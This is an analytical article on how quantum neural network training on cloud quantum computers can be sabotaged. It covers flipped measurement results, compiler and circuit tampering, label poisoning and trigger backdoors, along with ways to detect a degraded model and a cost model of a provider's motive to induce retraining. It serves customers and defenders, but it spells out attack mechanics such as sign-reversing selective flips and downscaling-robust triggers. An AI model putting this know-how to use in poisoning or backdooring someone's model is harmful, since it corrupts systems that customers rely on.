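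An attacker might flip only the 1s. Let e₀ be the probability of turning a 0 into a 1 and e₁ the probability of turning a 1 into a 0. Then

$$\langle Z\rangle' = (1-e_0-e_1)\langle Z\rangle + (e_1-e_0).$$

The average now shrinks and shifts by a fixed amount. *Experimental error mitigation using linear rescaling for variational quantum eigensolving* (2021) describes the same two effects for natural readout errors. The classical layer can also compensate for the shift by adjusting the constant it adds to each score.

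A constant t above 0.5 reverses the sign of every average, but training can compensate by reversing the signs of the weights. Flipping 90% of the bits is therefore no worse for training than flipping 10%. A constant t of 0.5 does the most harm because it leaves no signal.

The absorption is only partial for two reasons. First, larger weights amplify the extra shot error along with the signal. A customer who knows t can divide the averages by 1 − 2t, but this doesn't remove the extra error either. *Investigating the variance increase of readout error mitigation through classical bit-flip correction* (2021) examines how correcting flips increases variance. Second, the model has adapted to the flips. If the customer later runs it on a machine without them, the averages double while the constants in the classical layer stay the same, so some borderline predictions will change.

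### Flips that vary from run to run

An attacker can do more damage by varying the flip probability between circuits, because each slope depends on comparing two of them. Varying it randomly from one shot to the next makes no difference, because only the average probability affects the result.

Suppose the two shifted circuits for one angle have true averages of 0.70 and 0.50. The slope is half the difference, 0.10. If the attacker flips a quarter of the bits in the first circuit and leaves the second alone, the first average becomes 0.35, and the customer calculates

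$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.35-0.50) = -0.075.$$

The slope now has the wrong sign, so the optimiser moves the angle the wrong way. Any flip probability above about 14% in the first circuit would reverse this slope. The classical layer can't learn to compensate, because no single set of weights suits both circuits.

Someone who can see the submitted angles could apply such flips systematically, because the two circuits differ only by the shift in one angle. Random flips would do less harm, since they would push an angle sometimes in the right direction and sometimes in the wrong one, making training slower and more erratic.

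Selective flips can even imitate wrong labels. Take a model with two classes that predicts one class when a single average z is positive and the other when it is negative. With the label y written as +1 or −1, a common loss function is

$$L = \log\!\left(1+e^{-kyz}\right),$$

where k is a positive constant. If the attacker flips every bit for one image, z becomes −z, and the loss is the same as if the label had been wrong. The gradient is also the same, provided that the attacker flips the results of the shifted circuits for that image too. The attacker doesn't need the labels for this. Reversing the results for a random half of the images would leave the training set with about as many apparently wrong labels as right ones, and with two classes such labels teach the model nothing.

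All this follows from the arithmetic of flips. The experiments by Upadhyay and Ghosh don't test it, because they used QAOA and small standard circuits. The attacker would also have to track which image each circuit belongs to, which isn't difficult when the features arrive as rotation angles, because the same image always has the same angles.

### Altered circuits

Tampering with the circuit changes what the quantum computer calculates, even if it reports every result honestly. Kumar, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *SQUASH*, tested this on a simulated hybrid QNN with two data qubits. Ordinary neural-network layers reduce an image to two numbers, and the circuit encodes them. It then performs a SWAP test, which uses an extra qubit to measure how similar two quantum states are. The extra qubit gives 0 with probability

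$$P(0) = \frac{1+|\langle\psi|\phi\rangle|^2}{2},$$

which is 1 for identical states and one half for completely different ones. A final classical layer turns the similarities into a prediction.

The attack inserts extra SWAP operations, which exchange the states of qubits, so later parts of the circuit act on the wrong states. The table gives the accuracy for different numbers of malicious SWAP tests. "Clean" is the model with one proper SWAP test.

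| Dataset | Clean | One malicious test | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two digits | 96.0% | 43.9% | 35.2% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR, cats and dogs | 90.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 18.1% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 93.1% | 38.3% | 32.6% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR, ten classes | 77.4% | 34.1% | 27.2% | 15.8% |

Kumar and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 74.08%. In a targeted version tested on ten digits, accuracy on the chosen digit fell to 20.9%, but overall accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 85.2%.

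The two-class model's 21.8% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model has learned to tell the digits apart but usually gives the opposite answer. Its loss of 0.78 is also worse than the 0.69 (ln 2) it would get by ignoring the image and giving each digit a probability of one half. If the altered circuit stayed the same throughout, training should find at least that solution, and it could do much better by reversing the final layer. The figures make more sense if the circuit changed after the model had learned, or kept changing. Extra SWAP tests aren't harmful in themselves, since models with two or three proper ones still classified more than 95% of images correctly in the two-class task.

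In this attack, the victim downloads a QNN from a public code repository, and a malicious configuration file inserts the SWAPs when training starts. No quantum cloud provider is involved, so the experiment is evidence of how sensitive one kind of QNN is to changes in its circuit. A provider that rewrites circuits could insert the same operations, but it would have to do so without the customer noticing the longer running time. In the simulation, running time rose by 16% for the untargeted attack and 6% for the targeted one.

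### Tampering during compilation

Compilation is a natural place to hide a change because the compiler has to rewrite the circuit anyway. In *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) showed on real hardware that a minimal alteration can be enough to affect the results. They ran two standard circuits on IBM's 133-qubit ibm_torino, 100,000 times each, with and without the alteration.

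The first circuit entangles seven qubits. Measurements of the first and last should always agree, so an ideal machine gives 00 half the time and 11 the other half. Adding or changing one instruction destroyed this agreement. The second circuit runs Grover's search algorithm on three qubits and should find two marked answers, 101 and 110. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi changed which qubit one gate acted on, out of more than 100 in the compiled circuit. The output still had two peaks and looked like a successful search, but 111 had replaced 110 as one of the answers.

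Their attacker tampers with the compiler software and needs no access to the provider's systems. This fits IBM, whose customers compile their own circuits. On Braket, where the service normally compiles them, an insider could make the same change. *Trojan Attacks on Variational Quantum Circuits and Countermeasures*, by Das and Ghosh, also assumes an untrusted compiler and looks for where in a QAOA circuit a malicious gate would most reduce solution quality.

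A customer can't reliably detect tampering by compiling the circuit again and comparing the results. IBM's compiler, part of its Qiskit software, searches for an efficient arrangement from random starting points, so the same input normally gives a different circuit each time. Even identical circuits can produce different files when packaged for sending, because the file format includes random identifiers. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi therefore want to make the process repeatable. They write that their examples are not directly exploitable without another weakness, such as the customer compiling on an insecure computer.

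Neither of their circuits has anything to train, whereas a QNN could adapt to some alterations. If a compiler always adds 0.3 to a rotation angle, training settles on an angle that is 0.3 smaller, and the model is just as good. If the compiler resets a qubit immediately before measurement, that qubit's average is 1 for every image, and no choice of angles can recover the lost information. In the four-qubit example, the classical layer would then have only three useful averages. If the compiler removes an entangling gate, training may or may not be able to compensate by adjusting the other gates.

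If a Braket hybrid job reuses one compiled circuit throughout, a malicious edit to that circuit stays constant, which gives the QNN the best chance of adapting to it. The customer is harmed most when the edit disappears, because the learned angles no longer suit the circuit.

### Bad qubits and the wrong machine

An attacker can make the calculation worse without tampering with the circuit or the results. The qubits on a quantum computer vary in quality, and providers publish calibration data that list each qubit's recent error rates. The compiler uses these figures to choose the best qubits. Acharya and Saeed described in 2020 how a rogue element in the cloud could report false figures, so that the customer's program runs on inferior qubits. Upadhyay and Ghosh consider this attack less damaging than flipping results, and harder to carry out if the attacker also has to raise the error rates.

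As a rough calculation, if each two-qubit gate fails 0.5% of the time, a circuit with 20 of them runs without a gate failure in about 90% of shots. At a 3% failure rate, that falls to 54%. If failures mostly randomise the output, the averages shrink by about the same factor, much as they do when someone flips bits.

The attacker could also send the job to another machine. Phalak, Saki and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum PUF for Security and Trust in Quantum Computing*, point out that a customer relies on the provider's scheduler and can't verify where a result came from. Providers often have several machines with the same pattern of connections between qubits, and a large machine can contain the pattern of a small one, so a circuit compiled for one machine may run unchanged on another. A buggy scheduler might also switch machines to get through the queue faster, so a switch isn't necessarily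 sabotage. Phalak and colleagues expect the customer to get poorer results or wait longer for training to converge. Rahman and colleagues identify a related gap, the lack of a verifiable log of what the quantum processor executed.

Running a trained circuit on a different machine can increase its error even if that machine isn't worse overall. In *QNBAD*, Chu, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a circuit to estimate the energy of a small molecule while accounting for the noise of one IBM machine, Cairo. The circuit had a low error on Cairo but lost its advantage on two other machines, Kolkata and Brooklyn. On Brooklyn, it had the largest error of the three versions they compared. It had adapted to Cairo's noise, which differed from that of the other machines. A QNN trained on one machine and used on another might lose accuracy for the same reason, although the experiment didn't include a classifier.

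Switching machines in the middle of training would be more disruptive still. The two shifted circuits in the earlier example have true averages of 0.70 and 0.50. If the first runs on the machine that keeps 54% of the signal and the second on the one that keeps 90%, the customer receives about 0.38 and 0.45. The slope comes out as −0.04 when it should be 0.10, so the optimiser moves the wrong way even though nobody has falsified a number or altered a gate. This can happen only if the two circuits run separately, and circuits sent in the same job would normally run on one machine. *QML-PipeGuard* (2026) proposes a method for detecting tampering that replaces the requested quantum operation with a different one.

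### Training across several quantum processors

Future services may split one circuit between several small quantum processors, which creates another opportunity for tampering. In *Adversarial Effects on Expressibility and Trainability in Distributed Variational Quantum Algorithms*, Sadhu and Jose (2026) examine what happens if the attacker controls the network between the processors.

To perform a CNOT on qubits in two different processors, each processor needs one half of an entangled pair. The pair should be in the state

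$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\left(|00\rangle+|11\rangle\right).$$

The processors use up the entangled pair and exchange two ordinary bits to complete the gate. An attacker who runs the network can deliver a different pair. Sadhu and Jose prove that this produces a noisy gate, and they derive the noise from the state of the pair. The gate can therefore be noisy even when the customer's circuit, data and processors are intact.

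Some substitutions would be harmless. If the attacker always delivers (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, the gate flips the second qubit when the first is 0 instead of 1. This is the same as an ordinary CNOT followed by an extra flip, which the adjustable rotations can undo. Weakly entangled pairs are a bigger problem because they introduce noise that no rotation can remove.

Sadhu and Jose simulated a search for the lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule, using four qubits. With perfectly entangled pairs, training reached the correct energy. With weaker entanglement, it settled on a value outside the accuracy that chemists need. In separate six-qubit simulations, weaker entanglement also made the gradients smaller, even in shallow circuits that normally train well. When they reduced the entanglement to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and added qubits, the gradients collapsed however they chose the starting angles,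 leaving almost nothing to guide training.

Sadhu and Jose also argue that a careful attacker could keep the gradients large enough for training to look normal while steering it towards a wrong solution. The hydrogen example supports the claim about wrong solutions, since training did settle on a wrong energy. The six-qubit simulations mostly show gradients vanishing, so they are better evidence for stalled training than for hidden steering. Neither the example nor the simulations include a classifier, and Sadhu and Jose leave open whether such an attack is feasible on real hardware, where networks may purify weak entanglement before using it. IBM and Braket currently route each job to a single processor, so their customers don't yet depend on such a network.

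## When is a degraded model unusable, and could the customer tell why?

When training is corrupted, the provider usually still marks the job as complete, sends the bill and delivers a model, and no status page shows any downtime. The loss of integrity becomes a loss of availability later, when the customer needs the model and finds it unusable. A customer who can fall back on an earlier model or an ordinary classifier has wasted time and money but still has a working system.

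### Three thresholds

Whether a model is unusable depends on what the customer compares it with, most obviously their own requirement, which may be for something other than accuracy. When Ajmal and colleagues relabelled 15% of the attacks in their intrusion detector's training data, training ended near 76% accuracy, but the detector missed 38.7% of the attacks in the test set, too many for it to be useful in guarding a network.

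A stricter standard is to call a QNN unusable if it is less accurate than a classical model that the customer could train cheaply. Nowmi and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network that scored 96.6% on the ten MNIST digits and 95.9% on the Android malware. Their best QNNs scored 92.6% and 67.0% with correct labels and no noise, so by this standard every QNN in the study was unusable even without an attack.

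Nowmi and colleagues object that the comparison is uneven, because the classical network received the full inputs while the QNNs received a compressed version. This is a good reason not to dismiss QNNs as a research subject, but it matters less to a company that just wants to classify malware, since the company has the full inputs and no need to compress them.

The lowest accuracy threshold for a usable model is chance, which is 25% for four equally common classes, 10% for ten and 4.3% for 23. If some classes are more common than others, the fair comparison is with a model that always picks the most common class.

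The table applies all three to published results, with 90% as an example requirement. Kundu and Ghosh didn't train a classical network, so the MNIST-4 rows assume that one would do about as well on four digits as Nowmi and colleagues' network did on ten.

| Model | Accuracy | Meets a 90% requirement? | Beats a classical network? | Beats chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, best QNN, correct labels | 92.6% | Yes | No | Yes |
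| The same QNN, tested with 1% noise | 9.7% | No | No | No |
| MNIST-4, correct labels | 93.3% | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| MNIST-4, QUID at ε = 0.3 | 82.3% | No | No | Yes |
| MNIST-4, QUID at ε = 0.5 | 31.6% | No | No | Slightly |
| MNIST-4, QUID at ε = 0.7 | 0.99% | No | No | No |

### Accuracy far below chance

The model that scored 0.99% is the easiest to catch, because it had learned a systematically wrong mapping from images to labels. A customer could see this from 20 test images, since a four-class model that guesses at random would get all 20 wrong only 0.3% of the time.

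Accuracy near zero suggests that somebody or something mixed up the labels. Noise would leave the model near chance, because it shrinks the measured averages towards zero and so pushes the model towards giving every image the same label. A model that never learned anything would also score near chance. The mix-up could still be an innocent mistake, such as a script that numbers the classes from 0 in training and from 1 in testing.

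A customer can sometimes undo a systematic error. With two classes, they can reverse every answer. With four, renaming the labels works only if each class has its own wrong label, and QUID often gives several classes the same one. For example, if the model labels every 0, 1 and 2 as 3, and every 3 as 0, renaming can't separate the first three digits, so the customer can reach at most 50% accuracy.

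### How many test examples does it take?

Suppose a customer expects an accuracy of p₀ and wants to notice if it is really p₁. The customer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The number of test examples is then roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the accuracies, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many examples.

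| Fall in accuracy | Test examples needed |
|---|---|
| 93% to 32% | 4 |
| 93% to 82% | about 50 |
| 93% to 90% | about 500 |
| 93.3% to 92.6% | about 8,100 |

The first figure comes from an exact calculation, because the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. The customer tests four examples and raises the alarm if at least two are wrong. This gives a false alarm 2.7% of the time and detects the fall in accuracy 90% of the time. A few dozen examples would be more sensible in practice. With 30, the customer would expect the good model to get about 28 right and the bad one about ten, so a couple of mislabelled test images wouldn't matter.

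Small drops in accuracy are much harder to detect. A test set of 300, the size Kundu and Ghosh used, would reveal a drop from 93% to 90% only about 63% of the time. The last row of the table shows the difference they report for QUID on MNIST-4 at a poison ratio of 0.1.

Running 500 test circuits isn't a great expense, since a single training step took 1,568 circuits in the earlier example with 24 angles. The customer may find it harder to spare the labelled examples, which have to be held back from training.

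The bigger difficulty is knowing what accuracy to expect, because most customers have never trained an untampered version of the same model. If they train one for comparison and test each model on its own set of images, both scores contain chance error, and detecting a three-point drop in accuracy takes about 1,070 images per model. A customer with a fixed accuracy requirement doesn't need this comparison, because the threshold is known in advance.

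An overall score can also hide damage to one class. Kundu and Ghosh note that an attacker could adapt QUID to relabel only one class and leave the rest of the model working. In a ten-class problem, a test set of 40 has about four examples of each class, so a customer who worries about a particular class needs to test extra examples of it.

### Where to run the test

The customer has to keep the test labels. If the customer uploads one labelled file and the training script splits off a test set, an attacker who relabels the file also relabels the test examples. At a poison ratio of 0.7, a model that had learned consistent wrong labels would match about 70% of the altered test labels, so the customer would see a score of about 70% even though the model gets almost every example wrong.

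The test should also run on a machine other than the one under suspicion. An attacker who can alter circuits or results can stop tampering during the test and resume when the customer uses the model. They can also tamper with the test to make a good model look bad, so that the customer discards it. If the tampering was constant during training, the model may have adapted to it, so that it does well on that machine but worse on any other.

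A laptop can simulate a QNN with four or eight qubits, so the customer can often repeat the test on their own machine. If the model does badly on both the laptop and the quantum computer, the problem is probably in what it learned. If it does well only on the laptop, the cause is more likely to be the quantum computer, its noise or someone tampering with it. The comparison is imperfect because a model that adapted to noise during training may lose some accuracy in a noiseless simulation.

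### Honest causes of a bad model

Even when the customer knows that the model is bad, tampering is only one possible cause, and usually not the first to suspect. Noise alone can do as much damage as QUID. Nowmi and colleagues trained angle-encoded QNNs on the full MNIST dataset with correct labels, then tested them with and without a 1% error probability.

| Layers | No noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
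| 2 | 66.0% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 83.6% | 23.6% |
| 50 | 76.9% | 9.9% |

A customer who picked the best circuit on a noiseless simulator would choose ten layers and get 23.6% on a machine this noisy. The two-layer circuit, which looked worst on the simulator, would have been the best choice. The 50-layer circuit did worse than the ten-layer one even without noise. Nowmi and colleagues suggest that too much entanglement made the 50-layer circuit hard to train.

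A related problem is the barren plateau, a region where the loss is almost flat in every direction, so training has little slope to follow. In the standard theoretical case, a deep circuit with random starting angles, the typical slope halves with every two qubits added. At 20 qubits it's about 0.001. An average over 1,000 shots has a statistical error of up to 0.03, which hides a slope that small, and detecting it would take at least a million shots per circuit. To the customer, this looks much like an attacker flipping nearly half of the measured bits, because the loss barely moves in either case and the customer can't tell the two apart from the training log.

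The machine can also change during training. *Forte Down* (2025) is an incident report from IonQ, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers. Its Forte machine went offline on 19 October 2025. IonQ returned it to service the next day in a degraded state, with "minor instability and drift", and resolved the incident on 24 October. IonQ later explained that environmental changes had affected its ability to calibrate the machine. A customer who trained a QNN in those four days could have got a poor model without anyone doing anything wrong, but could at least have read the incident notice. In August 2026, IBM gave customers similar information by adding the machine's calibration data from the time of the job to its job pages.

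Sometimes a model scores badly because the customer chose a poor circuit. Kundu and Ghosh trained three circuits on the same correctly labelled MNIST-4 images with the same 5% noise, and the circuits scored 93.3%, 81.3% and 72.6%. QUID at a poison ratio of 0.3 reduced the best circuit to 82.3%. So a customer whose model scores 82% can't tell from the score whether the circuit is overcomplicated, or the circuit is good and 210 of the 700 labels are wrong.

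A customer might be able to detect changed labels by testing the trained model on its own copy of the training data. Suppose the provider ran the training loop, and the training script reported how often the model agreed with its training labels. If someone changed 30% of the labels after the upload, a model that is 82% accurate would agree with only about 58% to 63% of the labels in the altered set, but with about 82% of those in the customer's copy. A weak circuit, a noisy machine or labels that were already wrong when the customer received them wouldn't produce such a gap, so it would suggest that the labels changed after they left the customer. These figures are calculated, and neither group tested this check. It fails if the attacker can also falsify the script's reports.

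### Backdoors keep accuracy high

The discussion above assumes that tampering lowers accuracy, which a backdoor is designed to avoid. The attack in *HarmQ*, by Zhang and colleagues, adds a smooth wave pattern to some training images and labels them all as class 0. Small triggers, such as a white triangle in a corner, tend to vanish when the customer shrinks the images to fit on a few qubits. The wave survives because it is uniform within each block of pixels that the shrinking averages together. It also suits QNNs, which learn smooth patterns more easily than sharp ones.

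In simulations with four classes, the wave made the model output "0" at least 98.8% of the time. Accuracy on normal images usually stayed within about a percentage point of the clean model's. For one ten-layer circuit, it fell from 92.92% to 92.37%. By the formula above, detecting that drop would take about 13,800 test images, more than the 10,000 in MNIST's entire test set.

Q-DIBA, the input-aware attack by Zhang and colleagues, makes a different trigger for every image. About 80% of the training examples are normal, 10% carry their own trigger and the attacker's chosen label, and 10% carry another image's trigger but keep the correct label. The last group trains the model to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for. On MNIST, triggers worked 95% to 98% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by 2.0 to 4.3 points.

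A customer who knew the clean accuracy exactly could see a fall of four points. But ordinary differences between circuits and training runs are often larger. When Nowmi and colleagues tested a third backdoor, some models classified clean images up to 18% better than their baselines in relative terms, even without noise. A backdoor shouldn't improve a model, so this probably reflects ordinary variation, and it's large enough to hide the accuracy lost to either attack.

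As long as nobody uses the trigger, a backdoored model is about as useful to the customer as a clean one. The backdoor harms integrity but not availability, at least until the customer discovers it and has to withdraw the model. Retraining may not remove the backdoor quickly. *HarmQ*'s trigger still worked 84.8% of the time after 15 extra epochs on clean images, and Q-DIBA's triggers still worked 91.1% of the time after 20.

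### When the service itself fails

A customer can also lose access to the quantum computer altogether, which is a common and more familiar availability problem. IonQ (2026) took Forte offline for planned maintenance on 24 August 2026 and scheduled its return for 21 September. On 10 September, its Forte Enterprise 1 stopped processing jobs for about three hours. Pingoru's *Unexpected Outage on Forte* (2026), on a site that collects companies' status notices, lists six IonQ incidents between 29 September and 26 November. One was planned maintenance, and the others included two job-processing outages and an unplanned recalibration.

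IBM has had outages too. IBM (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 that its machine ibm_aachen was down, and the machine was running again by the 31st. On 28 and 29 May 2026, a problem affected job submission across IBM's platform. IBM (2026) warned that the queue would appear empty during the recovery, so a customer who looked only at the queue might have thought it was a good time to send a job.

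Even simulators can be unavailable. Quantinuum (2026), another quantum computer maker, scheduled maintenance for 7 and 8 March 2026. During that time, some of its emulators, which simulate its hardware, wouldn't run jobs of more than 28 qubits.

Queues can delay training even without an outage. In *Downtime during network upgrade* (2025), IBM told customers to expect longer waits while six of its machines were offline on 8 July 2025. Longer waits especially delay QNN training when every step has to queue again. If each of 50 steps waits an extra ten minutes, training finishes more than eight hours late.

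Providers sometimes retire machines permanently. IBM retired ibm_brisbane in November 2025, and ibm_torino, ibm_brussels and ibm_strasbourg by the end of April 2026. A customer whose QNN had adapted to the noise of one of these machines would have to test it on another machine and perhaps retrain it.

These failures are much easier to deal with than a corrupted model. The customer knows that something is wrong, the provider usually reports it, and the results from before the outage are still good. A customer who has saved the latest angles can resume training from them.

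### Interference between customers

Interference between customers who share a chip is harder to recognise because their jobs still finish. Operations on one qubit can disturb its neighbours, an effect called crosstalk. If two customers' circuits ran side by side, one customer could use crosstalk to spoil the other's results.

The Quantum Insider's *New Study Warns of Security Risks in Cloud Quantum Computers* reports that Northwestern University researchers tested this kind of attack on Rigetti's Ankaa-3 processor through Amazon Braket. The attack needs only an ordinary user account. The researchers placed circuits with 18 CNOT gates on both sides of a small victim circuit, ran each experiment 1,000 times, and compared the results with those of the same victim circuit in a quiet part of the chip. Attacking from both sides distorted the results 13% more on average than attacking from one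 side, and up to 35% more if one outlier is excluded. These percentages compare two attacks, so they don't show how wrong the victim's results were, and none of the victims was a QNN.

A crosstalk attack could be difficult to trace. *Pulse-to-Circuit Characterization of Stealthy Crosstalk Attack on Multi-Tenant Superconducting Quantum Hardware*, a 2025 paper, describes an attacker who controls the pulses on two qubits next to the victim's and shapes the interference to look like calibration drift or random noise. The interference would occur only while the attacker's jobs were running, and training works poorly when errors vary from one circuit to the next.

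For now, customers of the main services have little reason to suspect that another customer's job degraded their model. The review *Crosstalk In Contemporary Quantum Devices* (May 2026) reports that providers still control the scheduling and generally don't let customers share a chip freely. The Quantum Insider notes that most commercial services run different customers' jobs at different times. That could change if providers start running more jobs on each machine at once.

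## Why would someone in the cloud sabotage a customer's model?

How much a customer should worry about tampering depends partly on who would gain from it. The four main motives researchers have suggested are hurting a competitor, selling more machine time, saving money on the computation, and damaging an employer's reputation. Kundu and Ghosh propose the first two in a couple of sentences and don't work out whether either would be profitable.

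### Hurting a competitor

Kundu and Ghosh write that the attacker might want a competitive advantage, but they don't say in which market. The provider might sell a product that competes with the customer's, or a competitor might bribe one of the provider's employees. IBM, for example, developed some of the ready-made functions in its catalogue, so a company that develops a similar function on IBM's machines could be both its customer and its competitor. Such overlaps are common in cloud computing and aren't evidence of sabotage.

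A competitor gains from sabotage only if the customer depends on the QNN and notices the damage too late. Neither is very likely at the moment, because an ordinary neural network would often do the job better and a test on 30 examples reveals severe damage. The sabotage would therefore mostly cause a delay, which might matter if two companies were racing for the same contract. Otherwise, an insider who can open the training data would probably help the competitor more by copying it.

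A bribed employee also has less to lose than the provider. Suppose getting caught would cost the employee $1 million in lost salary and legal trouble, and the chance of getting caught is 5%. The expected loss is $50,000, so the employee would profit on average from any larger bribe. The provider might lose far more in business, but the employee doesn't bear that loss.

### Selling the training twice

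Kundu and Ghosh also suggest that the attacker could make money from the bad model itself. The customer might blame the circuit or the hyperparameters, change them, and pay for another training run or more epochs.

The possible income is easy to estimate. Take a QNN with four qubits and eight adjustable angles, and train it as Kundu and Ghosh trained theirs, on 700 examples for 30 epochs. With the parameter-shift rule, each example needs 16 shifted circuits and one unshifted circuit per epoch:

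$$700 \times 30 \times 17 = 357{,}000 \text{ circuits}.$$

At 1,000 shots each, 357,000 circuits take 357 million shots. SPSA needs only two circuits per example, so 30 epochs take 42,000 circuits and 42 million shots.

AWS's *Amazon Braket Pricing* lists a fee of $0.30 per task plus a per-shot fee that depends on the machine. IBM charges $96 per minute on its pay-as-you-go plan. IBM's *Workload usage* roughly estimates usage as two seconds plus 0.00035 seconds per shot, so 357 million shots would take about 34.7 hours.

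| Machine | Parameter shift | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, pay-as-you-go | $200,000 | $23,500 |
| Rigetti Cepheus | $259,000 | $30,500 |
| IQM Garnet | $625,000 | $73,500 |
| AQT IBEX-Q1 | $8.5 million | $1.0 million |
| IonQ Forte | $28.7 million | $3.4 million |

The IBM figures leave out the two-second overhead, which would add about $2,100 if each training step were one job. The Braket figures assume one task per circuit, but AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces program sets enabling customers to run quantum programs* describes how to put up to 100 circuits into one task on Rigetti and IQM machines. If Cepheus supports this, the parameter-shift bill would fall from $259,000 to about $153,000.

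The second run could cost more than the first. A customer who decides the circuit was too simple might double the number of angles to 16. Each example would then need 33 circuits per epoch, and the IBM bill would rise to about $388,000. Ten extra epochs with the original circuit would cost about $67,000. If training took 20 times as many iterations, as estimated earlier for QAOA, the bill would be $4 million, but hardly any customer would keep paying for that long.

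These prices are far too high for a four-qubit model, which a sensible customer would train on a desktop computer, as Kundu and Ghosh did. The motive for sabotage is more plausible for models too large to simulate, because the customer has no cheap alternative to the quantum cloud.

An attacker seeking to profit from the customer's second run would have to be the company itself or someone whose pay depends on sales. An outside intruder or an employee on a fixed salary would earn nothing from it. On Braket, the quantum processor's owner would have to tamper with circuits or results to cause a second run.

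### When does sabotage pay?

A company that considered this would have to weigh the extra income against the customers it might lose. A simple model of its expected gain is

$$E = q\,m\,R - a\,F - d\,V,$$

where

- R is the price of another training run, and m is the share of it that the provider keeps as profit;
- q is the chance that the customer pays for another run;
- a is the chance that the customer simply leaves, and F is the future profit from that customer;
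- d is the chance that the sabotage becomes known, and V is the cost to the provider if it does, mainly in lost customers.

Sabotage pays if E is above zero, which means

$$d < \frac{q\,m\,R - a\,F}{V}.$$

Only R comes from published prices. Suppose the customer buys a second run half the time, the provider keeps half the price as profit, and no customer leaves. At IBM's pay-as-you-go prices, the expected extra profit is then $50,000 with the parameter-shift rule and about $5,900 with SPSA. The table shows how small the chance of exposure has to be for sabotage to be profitable.

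| Cost of exposure (V) | Parameter shift | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | below 5% | below 0.6% |
| $10 million | below 0.5% | below 0.06% |
| $100 million | below 0.05% | below 0.006% |

A large provider with many customers would need to be almost certain of keeping any sabotage secret, which is hard because several employees might know about it and any of them could talk. The risk of exposure also grows with each customer it sabotages. If each act has a 1% chance of being exposed, a provider that does it to 100 customers has about a 63% chance of at least one exposure. A small vendor close to bankruptcy has much less to lose if it is caught.

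Sabotage can be unprofitable even if nobody discovers it. A customer with a bad model may conclude that the provider's machine is too noisy and go elsewhere. If half the customers do this, and each would have brought in $100,000 of later profit, the expected loss of $50,000 per customer cancels the whole gain in the parameter-shift case. IBM's Premium plan starts at 5,200 minutes a year at $48 a minute, or about $250,000 a year. Losing one such customer for a year would cost IBM more revenue than it would get from selling the parameter-shift run a second time.

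Sabotage meant to induce retraining therefore works only if customers blame themselves for the model's poor performance. The difficulty of identifying the cause protects the saboteur from exposure, but it doesn't make customers think they are at fault.

### Does competition prevent overselling?

Economists have a name for products and services where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called them credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways for the seller to cheat, which are easiest to see in a garage:

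- **Overtreatment:** the car needs oil, and the mechanic replaces the engine.
- **Undertreatment:** the car needs a new engine, and the mechanic adds oil.
- **Overcharging:** the mechanic adds oil and bills the customer for an engine.

Induced retraining is closest to overtreatment, except that the provider secretly causes the problem first, like a mechanic who breaks the engine. Unlike a mechanic, a quantum cloud provider usually doesn't tell the customer what to buy, so it relies on the customer seeing the bad model and deciding to train again.

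Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that a market can keep sellers honest if customers are alike, stay with the seller who made the diagnosis, and can either verify what the seller did or hold the seller liable for an inadequate result. When customers can verify the work, sellers stay honest because they set prices that earn them the same profit whatever the diagnosis. Suppose the oil costs the garage $50 and the engine costs it $2,000. A garage that charges $150 and $2,100 earns $100 either way and has no reason to lie. A garage that charges $150 and $3,000 has a reason to replace every engine, and customers who realise this will avoid it.

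A provider that charges by the shot or by the minute earns twice as much from two training runs as from one, so it has an incentive to sell runs the customer doesn't need. Competition would remove this incentive if it pushed the price down to the cost of running one more job, but that seems unlikely for quantum computers. Much of the expense is probably in building the machine and keeping it running, and the provider has to recover this from the price of each job. Overselling can therefore persist despite competition as long as customers can't tell that the first run should have been enough.

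A second opinion would help, but for a large QNN that means paying another provider for a full training run. Customers with their own experts are in a better position. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families.

A provider's incentive to make customers retrain also depends on its spare capacity. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, Darby and Karni analysed overtreatment when sellers have idle capacity, and charging for work not done when sellers have more demand than they can meet. The same distinction makes sense for quantum computers. If the machine would otherwise stand idle, almost the whole price of a second run is profit. If it has a long queue, the second run takes time that the provider could have sold to someone else, so m in the model falls towards zero. *Trustworthy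 and reliable computing using untrusted and unreliable quantum hardware* cites a 2021 study of IBM's machines in which the average wait was about an hour and more than 30% of jobs waited over two hours. A provider that busy would gain little from inducing a customer to retrain, though the figures are now five years old.

A provider with idle machines could also sell more without sabotaging anything. According to AWS's price list, error mitigation on IonQ's machines requires at least 2,500 shots per task. A task with 2,500 shots costs $200.30, while an ordinary one with 1,000 shots costs $80.30. Recommending error mitigation to customers who don't need it would be overtreatment in the usual sense, and much safer for the provider than altering labels.

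### Prepaid and reserved time

Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that the fixed part of a taxi fare discourages detours, because drivers earn more from many short trips than from one long one. Some quantum computing plans have a similar effect.

A customer who reserves Rigetti's Cepheus through AWS pays $4,100 an hour, however many tasks they run. IonQ also charges for reserved time, with no extra fee for jobs. A second training run therefore brings the provider more money only if it doesn't fit in the remaining hours and the customer has to book more. In that case, the provider has a financial motive to sabotage the first run.

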